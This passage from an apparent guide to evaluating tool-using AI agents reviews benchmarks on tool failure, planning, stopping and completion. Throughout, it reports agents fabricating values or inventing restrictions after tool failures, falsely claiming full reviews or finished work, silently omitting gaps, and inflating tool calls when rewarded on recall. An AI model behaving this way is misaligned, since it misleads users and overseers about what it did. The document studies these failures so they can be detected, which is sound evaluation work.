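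ToolFailBench's tools always return a usable value, but real tools sometimes don't. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions about things like account balances and stock levels, forcing it to call a tool that could not supply the answer. In 14.10% of its responses, the model either gave a value that the result did not support or blamed a made-up restriction. This rate depended largely on how the tool reported the failure. It was 0% when the result was marked as an error, and 45.3% when the result was marked "ok" and the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]".

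Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering. A tester can build the same case for the shoe return by having `find_orders` report success with the price of the boots left blank. The agent should then say that it can't see the price. If it offers the customer $120, it fails the fourth question, even though it made the call correctly.

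### Answers without any tool call

Some agents often call no tools on difficult questions, where one would expect them to search most. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical research questions, ten tools for searching papers, trials and databases, and up to ten rounds to use them. On the main set of 1,969 questions, DeepSeek-V4 responded without calling a tool 31.3% of the time. On a harder set drawn from published research priorities, the zero-tool rate was 65% for GLM-5.1, 62% for DeepSeek-V4 and 22% for Qwen3.6. Some of these responses recited an answer from memory and others declined to attempt the question, so the zero-tool rate overstates how often agents answered from memory.

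The missing calls may not have done any harm. Jeong also ran GLM-5.1 without tools on the 657 hardest questions, and it solved 30.8%, compared with 26.6% with tools. GPT-5.5 solved 60.8% without tools and 66.7% with them. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage. The models may already know much of the relevant literature. Alternatively, the grading may not reward retrieval enough, since GLM-5.1 scored at least as well without tools even on criteria that required real cited evidence.

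The citations give some grounds for suspicion of the second kind. The three agents produced 4,863 citations, and under 1% of them pointed to nothing. Of the rest, one language model judge found that 15.9% did not support the claim they were attached to, and a second judge found 10.6%. Checking only that the links work would not have caught these, so to answer the fourth question the tester has to compare the claim with the content of the source.

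A zero-tool rate is therefore best treated as a warning. A tester can find out whether a call was needed by running the same tasks without the tools, as Jeong did, or by setting tasks that depend on facts the model can get only from a tool, such as the contents of a particular customer's order.

### How many tools to show the agent

The shop's agent has four tools, and the scaffold can describe all of them in every prompt. An agent connected to hundreds of tools usually gets a shortlist that a search system picks for each request. If the shortlist omits the right tool, the agent can't choose it, and the tester should not count the failure against the model.

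A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but so is a longer random one. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, correct for this. With $N$ tools in total, $R$ of them suitable and $K$ shown, a random shortlist contains a suitable tool with probability

$$P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \binom{N-R}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K},$$

which is simply $K/N$ when one tool is suitable. Their measure, bits over random, compares this with the observed rate:

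$$\text{BoR} = \log_2\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Repantis and colleagues pooled 370 BFCL functions and ranked them for each request with a keyword search. The top 20 included the right function 87.5% of the time, against 5.4% by chance, for a score of 4.0 bits. Each extra bit means the search does twice as well relative to chance. The top 50 included the right function 90.8% of the time, but the chance rate rises to 13.5%, so the score drops to 2.7 bits. Showing all 370 would always include the right function but score zero, because a random selection of that size would too.

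They then used the measure as a reward to train a small program that chooses how many tools to shortlist for each request. Its shortlists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right function 90.3% of the time, almost as often as the fixed list of 50.

Whether shorter lists help the agent is a separate matter. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one tool from each list for 120 requests:

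| Shortlist | Right tool is on the list | Claude picks it when it is there | Claude ends up with the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The middle column, which Repantis and colleagues stress, counts only requests for which the list contained the right tool. The adaptive list beats the fixed list of five by 6 points there, but it lacked the right tool more often. Leaving out those requests has a stronger effect when the search ranked the right tool second to fifth. For these rankings, Claude picked correctly 76.8% of the time from adaptive lists that contained the tool and 60.9% of the time from lists of five. When the requests with missing tools are included, the lists of five do better, at about 61% to 48%.

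So the choice should rest on the last column, where the fixed list of five is ahead by two requests. Adaptive lists may do better with large, messy catalogues. On ToolBench, a benchmark with 3,251 tools, the adaptive method found 16.7% of the tools that the search had ranked sixth to twentieth, which a list of five can never include. The fixed list still did better overall, by 64.7% to 61.9%. The correction for chance is useful mainly for comparing search systems across catalogues of different sizes. It does not by itself show how many tools to list to get the most refunds right.

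### Precision, recall and F1

A whole task involves several calls, and the tester may want one number for how well they match the calls that the task required. Let $C$ be the calls the agent made, $C^{*}$ the required calls, and $m$ the number of matches between them, with each call matched at most once. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{|C^{*}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

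Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were required. Recall is the share of the required calls that the agent made. F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low.

The good run of the shoe return had five calls: find the order, read the return rules, ask the customer, refund the boots and send a confirmation. Suppose another agent searches for last year's orders as well, which is needless, and never reads the rules. It makes five calls, four of which match, so precision and recall are both 4/5 and F1 is 0.8. With one needless call and one missing call the two measures always come out equal. They separate in the other two attempts below:

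| Attempt | Calls made | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needless call, one missing | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Finds the order and stops | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| All five required calls and 15 others | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

An extra call can never lower recall, because the number of required calls is fixed and the number of matches cannot fall. An agent scored on recall alone therefore does best by calling every tool with every plausible argument. Training with recall as the reward reinforces this behaviour. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), an agent trained this way averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed.

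The result also depends on what counts as a match. If the tester compares only the set of tool names, the needless search in the first attempt no longer counts as an error, because the agent needed `find_orders` anyway. Precision rises to 1, recall becomes 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. Refunding the wrong pair would also count as a match. *ARCHER* (2026), which scores calculator calls, uses a stricter rule that compares the quantities, the type of operation and the position in the sequence. A rule on position can reject valid runs, as any fixed reference path can.

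Tasks that need no tool call must be scored separately. Under *ARCHER*'s formulas, which replace a zero denominator with 1, an agent that correctly makes no call gets zero for both precision and recall. BFCL and ToolFailBench avoid this by reporting results for such tasks separately.

F1 also gives every call the same weight. An agent that makes one needless search and every required call except the refund scores 0.8 too, even though the customer gets no money. F1 can help explain why an agent's attempts fail, but only after the outcome check has identified which ones failed.

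## Measuring planning and task decomposition

F1 does not measure the order of calls. An agent that refunds the boots and then reads the return rules makes the same five calls as one that reads the rules first, and both score 1. The tester has to examine the agent's plan to tell them apart.

A plan consists of subtasks, the dependencies between them, the order in which the agent works through them, and any revision it makes when something changes. Testers usually draw the subtasks as points in a graph, with an arrow wherever one has to come before another. *HyperAgent* (2026), a system in which a model draws such a graph before acting, uses arrows for data that a later subtask needs and for effects that it relies on. The shoe return has four arrows:

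- Finding the order comes before asking which pair, because the agent doesn't yet know that there are two.
- Asking comes before the refund, which needs the customer's choice and consent.
- Reading the return rules comes before the refund, because the shop's domain rules say so.
- The refund comes before the confirmation.

A graph built only from the tool schemas would miss the third arrow, because `issue_refund` runs even if the agent has never read the rules. A graph can also be too strict, treating a customary order as compulsory. *ParaAgent* (2026) separates hard dependencies, where a tool needs a value or state that another produces, from soft ones, where the order may vary with the task. In a library of 50,011 tools, its language model judges found 43,087 hard dependencies and 104,416 soft ones.

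### Two valid orders of the same steps

The five steps are finding the order (F), reading the rules (R), asking the customer (A), paying the refund (P) and confirming it (C). The arrows allow three sequences: FRAPC, RFAPC and FARPC. Suppose the tester has recorded FRAPC as the reference, and two agents do the same steps in other sequences. One reads the rules before finding the order, which is valid, but the other pays the refund before reading the rules, which the arrows don't allow.

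| Measure | RFAPC (valid) | FAPRC (breaks a rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 0 | 0 |
| Edits needed to reach the reference | 2 | 2 |
| Share of steps in the reference order | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of dependencies satisfied | 4/4 | 3/4 |

The third measure comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, a study of coding agents. For a reference plan with $m$ steps, let $i_k$ be the position at which step $k$ first appears in the agent's run. The score is

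$$\text{POC} = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m},$$

where LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most steps one can keep, without moving any, so that they follow the reference order. For RFAPC the positions of F, R, A, P and C are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Dropping the 2 leaves four in increasing order, so the score is 4/5. For FAPRC the positions are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5, and dropping the 4 gives the same result.

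Exact matching wrongly fails the first agent, and the two softer measures don't distinguish a harmless swap from a breach of the rules. These measures would also make an agent look inconsistent if it used a different valid order on each run. Only the dependency count separates the two agents, and 3/4 is still too high a score for an agent that paid a refund before checking whether it should. The tester should fail any run that issues the refund before completing the steps it depends on.

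### Stated plans and executed plans

Many scaffolds prompt the agent to write a plan before it starts. A written plan is easy to grade, but the agent may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three open models wrote a plan for each task and then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop. The plan stayed in context, but nothing enforced it. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

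On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On the fourth, a set of website tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In a simulated household game, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, and 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

The judged quality of a plan was also a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed. In the household game, a language model judge gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans 2.84 out of 3 on average, and the agent succeeded 48% of the time. With a scaffold that split the task into subgoals and forced the agent to work through them, the plans scored slightly lower, at 2.72, but success rose to 85%. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.181 in either direction. This may be partly because nearly all the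 plans scored well, which left little variation in the scores.

The percentages for plan-following are rough. After correction for chance, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues got 0.99 with a coarser scheme that sorted each action of a coding agent into broad phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the patch. Phases like these are probably a better unit for scoring than the steps the agent wrote down.

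Across 21,120 coding runs, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that removing the standard plan from the prompt lowered success, and that a poor plan lowered it more than having no plan. But an agent should sometimes abandon its plan. If it has written "refund the boots" and then reads that the return window has closed, following the plan would be a mistake. Testers should therefore score the order of the agent's actions, and use the stated plan mainly to find out why an attempt failed.

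### Milestones and forbidden events

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, built a dependency graph into the scoring itself. Their benchmark has 1,032 scenarios for a phone assistant with 34 tools. In one, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones, or events that must happen, are:

1. The settings database shows cellular service switched on.
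2. The agent looks up the contact, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the tool for sending messages, after both.
4. The message database holds the right text to the right number.

The scorer compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation, gives every pairing a similarity between 0 and 1, and looks for the assignment with the highest average that respects the arrows. Either order of the first two milestones can therefore earn full marks. Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. The final score is

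$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0),$$

where $\text{score}_{M+}$ is the milestone average and the second factor drops to 0 if the run matches a minefield at all. For the shoe return, a refund before the customer's yes would be a natural minefield.

The 2024 results are out of date, but two of them are still useful for design. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse than some smaller models when one tool depended on another's effect, because they sent both calls at once. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on tasks that lacked a necessary tool, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o, because it avoided the minefields by doing very little. It scored only 9.5 on tasks needing several calls. Writing good milestones is slow, and Lu and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to a larger benchmark.

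Partial credit for milestones is informative when agents complete so few tasks that completion rates can't distinguish them. It is also fair when parts of a task are useful on their own, as when an agent processes two of a customer's three returns.

Milestone scoring rewards unfinished work when the value lies in the last step. Suppose a shoe return has four equal milestones: order found, rules read, consent obtained and refund recorded. An agent that always stops just before the refund averages 0.75. Another agent completes seven returns out of ten and does nothing on the other three, so it averages 0.70. The first agent ranks higher even though it has never refunded a customer. Half-finished work can even be worse than none, for instance if an agent cancels an order and never places the replacement. Testers should rank agents by completed tasks and use the milestones to locate failures.

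### Distance from the cheapest plan

An agent can satisfy every dependency and still waste money. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, measure this with travel-planning tasks, such as choosing a hotel, that an agent can complete through many different sequences of tools. The standard task has five steps. Each step has a basic tool whose cost the benchmark draws at random between 15 and 25 units, afresh for every query. Composite tools perform several consecutive steps in one call. One that covers $k$ steps costs

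$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; 0.01k),$$

which is the sum of the basic costs plus a little random noise. If two steps cost 20 and 18 separately, the composite tool might cost 37.9 and save a tenth of a unit. The agent can see all the prices, and no single tool does the whole task. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, gives the cheapest sequence.

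The table shows how often models followed exactly that sequence and how much extra they spent on average in runs that reached the goal. The greedy rule always picks the tool with the lowest cost per step.

| | Exact match, 5 steps | Extra cost | Exact match, 8 steps | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 0.060 | 74.8% | 0.311 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 0.312 | 35.2% | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 0.108 | 6.3% | 0.525 |
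| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 0.269 | 3.4% | 0.524 |

The planning gap appears smaller when measured by cost than by match rates, which Liu, Qian and colleagues read as showing a substantial gap. On a five-step plan costing about 100 units, the greedy rule misses the cheapest path nearly nine times in ten but overspends by only about a quarter of one per cent. Exact match mostly tests whether the model can add up many nearly equal prices. Redundant calls waste far more than choosing a slightly more expensive path. DeepSeek-V3.1 overspent by 2.221 units on average, but by only 0.200 once the researchers excluded runs with repeated or surplus calls.

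CostBench can also change the situation in four ways while the agent is working. It can ban the tool the agent has just tried to use or have the user change a preference, and it tells the agent about either change. It can also redraw all the prices or remove composite tools of a certain length, both without telling the agent. The benchmark spaces these blocking events roughly evenly along the remaining cheapest path, keeps the task solvable, and recalculates the cheapest path from the agent's current position.

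Price changes reduced the match rate most, by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 matched the cheapest path in only 34.9% of runs. Banning a tool altered the cheapest path more, yet it lowered these two models' match rates by only about 5 to 10 points, which suggests that they had more trouble noticing an unannounced change than replanning after it. Liu, Qian and colleagues don't report the extra cost after a change, because total costs aren't comparable once the cheapest path has changed. The extra cost may well be as small as before. All the models date from 2025, so the match rates are probably out of date.

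### Parallel calls, chains and several servers

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of multiple valid orders by using only two types of task. In parallel tasks, no call depends on another, so the answer key is an unordered set of calls. In sequential tasks, each call needs the previous one's output, so the key is a chain with one valid order. The benchmark has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools. Its exact-match score compares only tool names, and a separate score covers the arguments.

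Claude 4 matched the key on 84.6% of plainly worded parallel tasks and 81.9% of sequential ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85.1% and 80.7%. Weaker models dropped more, with GPT-5 mini falling from 81.7% to 69.3%. But when the parallel requests only hinted at what the user wanted, both Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to about 44%. For the strongest models, working out which tools a vague request calls for was much harder than putting them in order. Scores also fell as tasks required more tools, most steeply between three and five. The shoe return is neither purely parallel nor purely sequential, because reading the rules can go in any of three places while the other steps must follow a fixed order.

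*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic mixture of 104 tasks on 28 live servers with 250 tools. Of these tasks, 48 need two or three servers, and every task comes with ten additional, irrelevant servers. A language model judge scores "dependency awareness", meaning whether the agent respected the constraints between tools, and "parallelism", meaning whether it avoided redundant calls and ran independent ones together.

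GPT-5's score for dependency awareness rose from 0.627 out of 1 on single-server tasks to 0.676 on multi-server ones, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.578 to 0.499 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.379 to 0.326. Parallelism scores were low for every model, and the highest overall was 0.359, from OpenAI's o3. These agents wrote valid calls almost every time, so formatting doesn't explain the low scores. The scores are open to some doubt because the judge, o4-mini, works from an analysis of the dependencies that it drafted when it wrote the tasks, and it may mark down a good route that the analysis missed.

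### Recovery after a fault

The newest evidence on replanning comes from ToolMaze, a benchmark that breaks one or more tools along the agent's route. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark, lists every valid path in advance, so an agent that switches to an equivalent tool gets full credit. Faults can be explicit, such as an error message, or silent, such as a well-formed result with a wrong value, and either temporary or permanent. If a permanent fault leaves no other path, the correct response is to stop.

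They report success, the share of faults from which the agent recovered, and the cost of recovering. For one run, the cost is

$$1 - \frac{c^{*}}{\max(c,\, c^{*})} \times s,$$

where $c$ is the number of calls the agent made from the fault onwards, $c^{*}$ is the fewest that would have done, and $s$ is 1 if it completed the task and 0 if not. An agent that needed three calls and made six scores 0.5, and one that failed scores 1.

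The table gives success rates. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the prompt included a warning about tool failures and descriptions of ways to recover.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (no warning given) | 77.0% | 71.3% |
| Explicit, temporary | 49.0% / 75.5% | 59.8% / 65.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% / 39.5% | 30.0% / 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% / 27.8% | 6.8% / 43.3% |
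| Silent, permanent | 6.0% / 25.3% | 9.0% / 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude almost fully recovers from a temporary error message, where retrying is enough. Silent faults remain hard even with the warning, which fits what Sethi and colleagues found when tools returned "ok" with the value missing. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test of more specific help, in which a monitoring program added a note to the faulty result describing the fault and listing tools that could help. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

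A tester can add both kinds of fault to the shoe return. In one version, `find_orders` times out on the first call, and the agent only has to try again. In the other, `find_orders` returns a delivery date for the boots that is still three weeks away. The agent should question that date before issuing a refund. If it refunds the boots anyway, the tester knows that it failed to notice the fault, because its steps were in the correct order.

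## Measuring when the agent stops

After a fault, an agent can try again, try something else or give up. If the attempt fails, the tester needs to know whether the agent gave up too soon or too late. Agents make four errors in stopping:

| Error | Example from the shoe return | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing too early | The agent reads the return rules, thanks the customer and stops | A closing message, a failed outcome check, and calls still available |
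| Continuing after further work has stopped paying | It looks up the order three more times after the refund | Calls made after the check has passed, or after a run of useless results |
| Claiming completion falsely | It announces a refund that it never issued | A claim in the last message with no successful write to match |
| Persisting with an impossible task | The boots arrived 45 days ago and it keeps trying to refund them | Repeated refusals or errors up to the call limit, or a broken rule |

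The scaffold should log why each run ended, because an agent that quits and an agent that hits its call limit both produce a plain failure. The tester can also rerun the outcome check after every call. If the verdict first becomes 1 after call $t^{*}$ and the agent makes $T$ calls in all, then $T - t^{*}$ of them came too late to matter. (In the good run the refund is the fourth call and the confirmation is the fifth, so the check should require the confirmation too, or it will count as waste.)

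One attempt can contain several of these errors. An agent that says "your refund is on its way" and stops before issuing it has finished early and made a false claim. If it instead says "I couldn't issue your refund", it has still finished early, but the customer knows to contact the shop.

### When another call is worth making

Suppose a customer asks whether boots worn outdoors once can still go back. The agent could search the help pages or answer from what it already knows. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong or missing one 0. Write $p_0$ for the chance of being right now, $p_1$ for the chance of being right if the next call helps, $q$ for the chance that it does help, and $c$ for the cost of the call on the same scale. Answering now is worth $p_0$. Making one more call and then answering is worth

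$$q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0 - c,$$

so the agent should continue if

$$q\,(p_1 - p_0) > c.$$

With $p_0 = 0.4$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$, a call with $q = 0.3$ gains 0.15, which is more than $c$, so it is worth making. At $q = 0.05$ it gains 0.025, which is less than $c$, so the agent should stop. The break-even point is $q = 0.1$.

Useless results should lower $q$. Suppose there is an even chance that the search tool is broken, and a working search helps 60% of the time. Then $q$ starts at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. After one useless result, the chance that the tool works falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and $q$ falls to 0.17, which is still high enough to continue. After a second, $q$ is 0.08 and the agent should stop.

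The rule looks only one step ahead, so it ignores what a call makes possible later. Suppose the answer depends on two pages, and finding just one leaves $p_0$ at 0.4. The rule then assigns no value to the first search. But if each search succeeds 60% of the time, the agent finds both pages with probability 0.36, which is worth 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. The expected cost is 0.08, because the agent makes the second search only if the first one worked. The rule can err only by stopping too early, because if one more call is worth its cost, the option of further calls can't make it worth less.

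The rule also treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, which is false for refunds. It leaves out other actions, such as asking the customer a question.

### Knowing that a source has failed

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop as useless results accumulate. It used HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Every question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs. The agent had eight actions per question, and with each it could search the knowledge base, look up a keyword or finish with an answer.

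The researchers made the source fail by replacing a result with a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. They used six schedules, in which the source worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down from the third result onwards. An agent that always leaves at the first failure does badly on some of these schedules, and so does one that never leaves.

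The agent's rating of each result was recorded separately from its next action. After each result, the conversation was copied, and the model was asked in the copy whether the last result was USEFUL or USELESS. The question and reply never appeared in the agent's own conversation, so neither could influence its next action.

Every model with recorded judgments called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When they first saw a paragraph with a needed fact, most of these models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, so the models were not simply calling everything useless.

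Five of the seven agents usually kept searching after five useless judgments in a row, answering at that point on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer there. For the three smallest models, answering at that point succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time, so stopping would have raised their success rate as well as saving calls.

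### Comparing histories at the same step

It is harder to show why an agent stops when it does. If a source fails from the start, the number of failures rises as the agent takes more actions. An agent that always answers at its sixth action, regardless of failures, will therefore seem to respond to them. In a simulation, such an agent scored 0.50 on the measure that Zhang, Wan and colleagues had first planned to use.

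They replaced it with a comparison between histories of equal length. Take two runs that have each returned four results. In one, the agent judged all four useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the rest useless. An agent that goes by the clock is equally likely to answer in both, and an agent that responds to accumulated failure is more likely to answer in the first. The measure is

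$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}),$$

pooled over decisions after three to six results.

An agent that already has one useful result may have good reason to answer, which pushes $\Delta$ below zero. The researchers therefore fitted a second model to separate the effect of having a useful result from the effect of accumulating useless judgments. Each further useless judgment lowered the small unaided agents' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so having a useful result does not account for their results.

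### Prompts, stated budgets and an enforced rule

The agents may simply have lacked information, since the original prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that an unanswered question counts as wrong. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt. They also tried having the scaffold remove every action except finishing once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. The table gives average success over the six schedules, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

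| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Permission and the five-result rule in words | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
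| Five-result rule enforced | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Judged only by success, a stated budget looks about as good as the enforced rule for three of the models and better for Qwen2.5-7B, but the two work quite differently. When told their budget, the three smaller models mostly waited for the last action and then answered.

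Doubling the stated budget from 8 to 16 actions moved Llama-3.1-8B's median answer on a failing source from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Its tool calls rose from 7.0 to 14.4 per question, while its success rate on failing sources went from 5.7% to 5.0%. Under the enforced rule, it answered at the sixth action with either budget and made about five calls.

The positive $\Delta$ under the enforced rule is expected, since the scaffold stopped the agent. The gains in success are better evidence that the rule helps. It raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for all four models in the table and for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it outperformed a version triggered by random signals by 1 to 3 points. The agent's own judgment may not be essential, though, because a crude program that labelled a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well.

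Stopping on the evidence also doesn't always score highest. When the prompt gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its budget and a price of 0.05 per call, the model answered nearly every question regardless of the evidence and scored 66.3%, against 61.1% under the enforced rule. Some fixes for badly formatted answers favoured the priced version, so the true gap is probably smaller. A developer whose deadline never changes might still reasonably choose the priced prompt.

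The threshold of five also suits these particular schedules. When the source recovered only after five failures, the enforced rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7%, because it stopped the agent just before the source recovered. A developer would have to tune the threshold to how long real outages last.

Most of the models are small and the failures are artificial. With harder failures, where the useless paragraphs were on topic, the open models answered after five judgments of "useless" on 2% to 23% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested, was the only one whose unprompted stopping depended partly on the evidence, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

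A scaffold could also abandon whole runs that look hopeless. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from the model's internal activations as early as the first round. They set their system to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a different signal, the agent's uncertainty, was of limited use for predicting failure partway through long research tasks.

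### Finishing early and carrying on past the end

Long tasks produce the opposite problem. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 business tasks of increasing size, measured by the volume of text passing through the tools in a successful reference run. Sizes ranged from 64,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million, and larger tasks had a larger call allowance. On average, agents completed 90.4% of the subgoals in the smallest tasks and 46.8% in the largest.

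Running out of calls does not explain most of this decline. Among failed attempts in which the agent submitted a final answer, the share that ended with under a quarter of the subgoals done and over half the calls unused was 2.4% for the smallest tasks, 15.3% for medium ones and 54.0% for the largest.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents pursue a patient's case, found a similar pattern. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called finish with required work still undone, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. In nearly all of those 744 runs, the agent had done some work before stopping.

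The split between stopping early and reaching the 150-action limit differed by model, which affects the choice of fix. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, so raising it would probably not help that model. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs and might benefit from a higher limit. Stopping early may also be a symptom of poor planning, because *BABA-Bench* attributes most unfinished cases to agents not finding the route to the end.

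A scaffold can prevent an agent from stopping when the evidence does not support it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested such a guard by starting agents from points where the work was incomplete but recoverable. None of the 66 runs with the guard ended prematurely without support, compared with 40 of 66 under the comparison controller. However, preventing a premature ending does not ensure that the agent completes the work. On three kinds of fault that were new to the system, the guard cut premature endings from 6 of 18 to none, but properly supported completions rose only from 30 to 31 of 36.

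Some agents reach the goal but don't stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that move around a simulated environment and must report when the task is done. InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, and in most of those it kept wandering. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal without reporting it in 4 episodes. A check on the final state alone would pass all of these runs except any in which the wandering undid the work.

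### False claims of completion

To detect a false claim, the tester must judge, for each attempt, both whether the agent did the work and whether the agent reported doing it. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the error as a report score of 1 with an execution score of 0. An honest report of failure scores 0 on both, so it does not count as this error.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, applied this to file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. They ran 12 models on five reviews that were long but feasible, since all the files fitted within each model's context window. They used a lenient test, counting a file as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it.

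Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it kept quiet about the gap. Four of the models show how much the form of the error varies:

| Model | Covered every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: did not mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
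| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |

Grok-4.6 usually left the gap out of its report rather than making a false statement about it. A tester who counted only false statements would therefore rank it as by far the most honest of these models, although a reader of its report would be no better informed.

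The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed more, 76.8%, but had warned their users. The researchers chose large, complex collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary tasks.

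An agent can make a false claim even when it hasn't skipped any work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived.

Asking another model to read the transcript is a poor way to catch false claims of success. Advani tested five judge models on τ²-bench conversations, scoring how well they separated false successes from real ones. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. None exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification in the prompt. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83. When each method flagged one conversation in ten for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false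 successes and the best judge caught 13%.

But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when moved from airline conversations to retail ones. It is therefore useful mainly where the tester cannot run an outcome check.

### Impossible tasks

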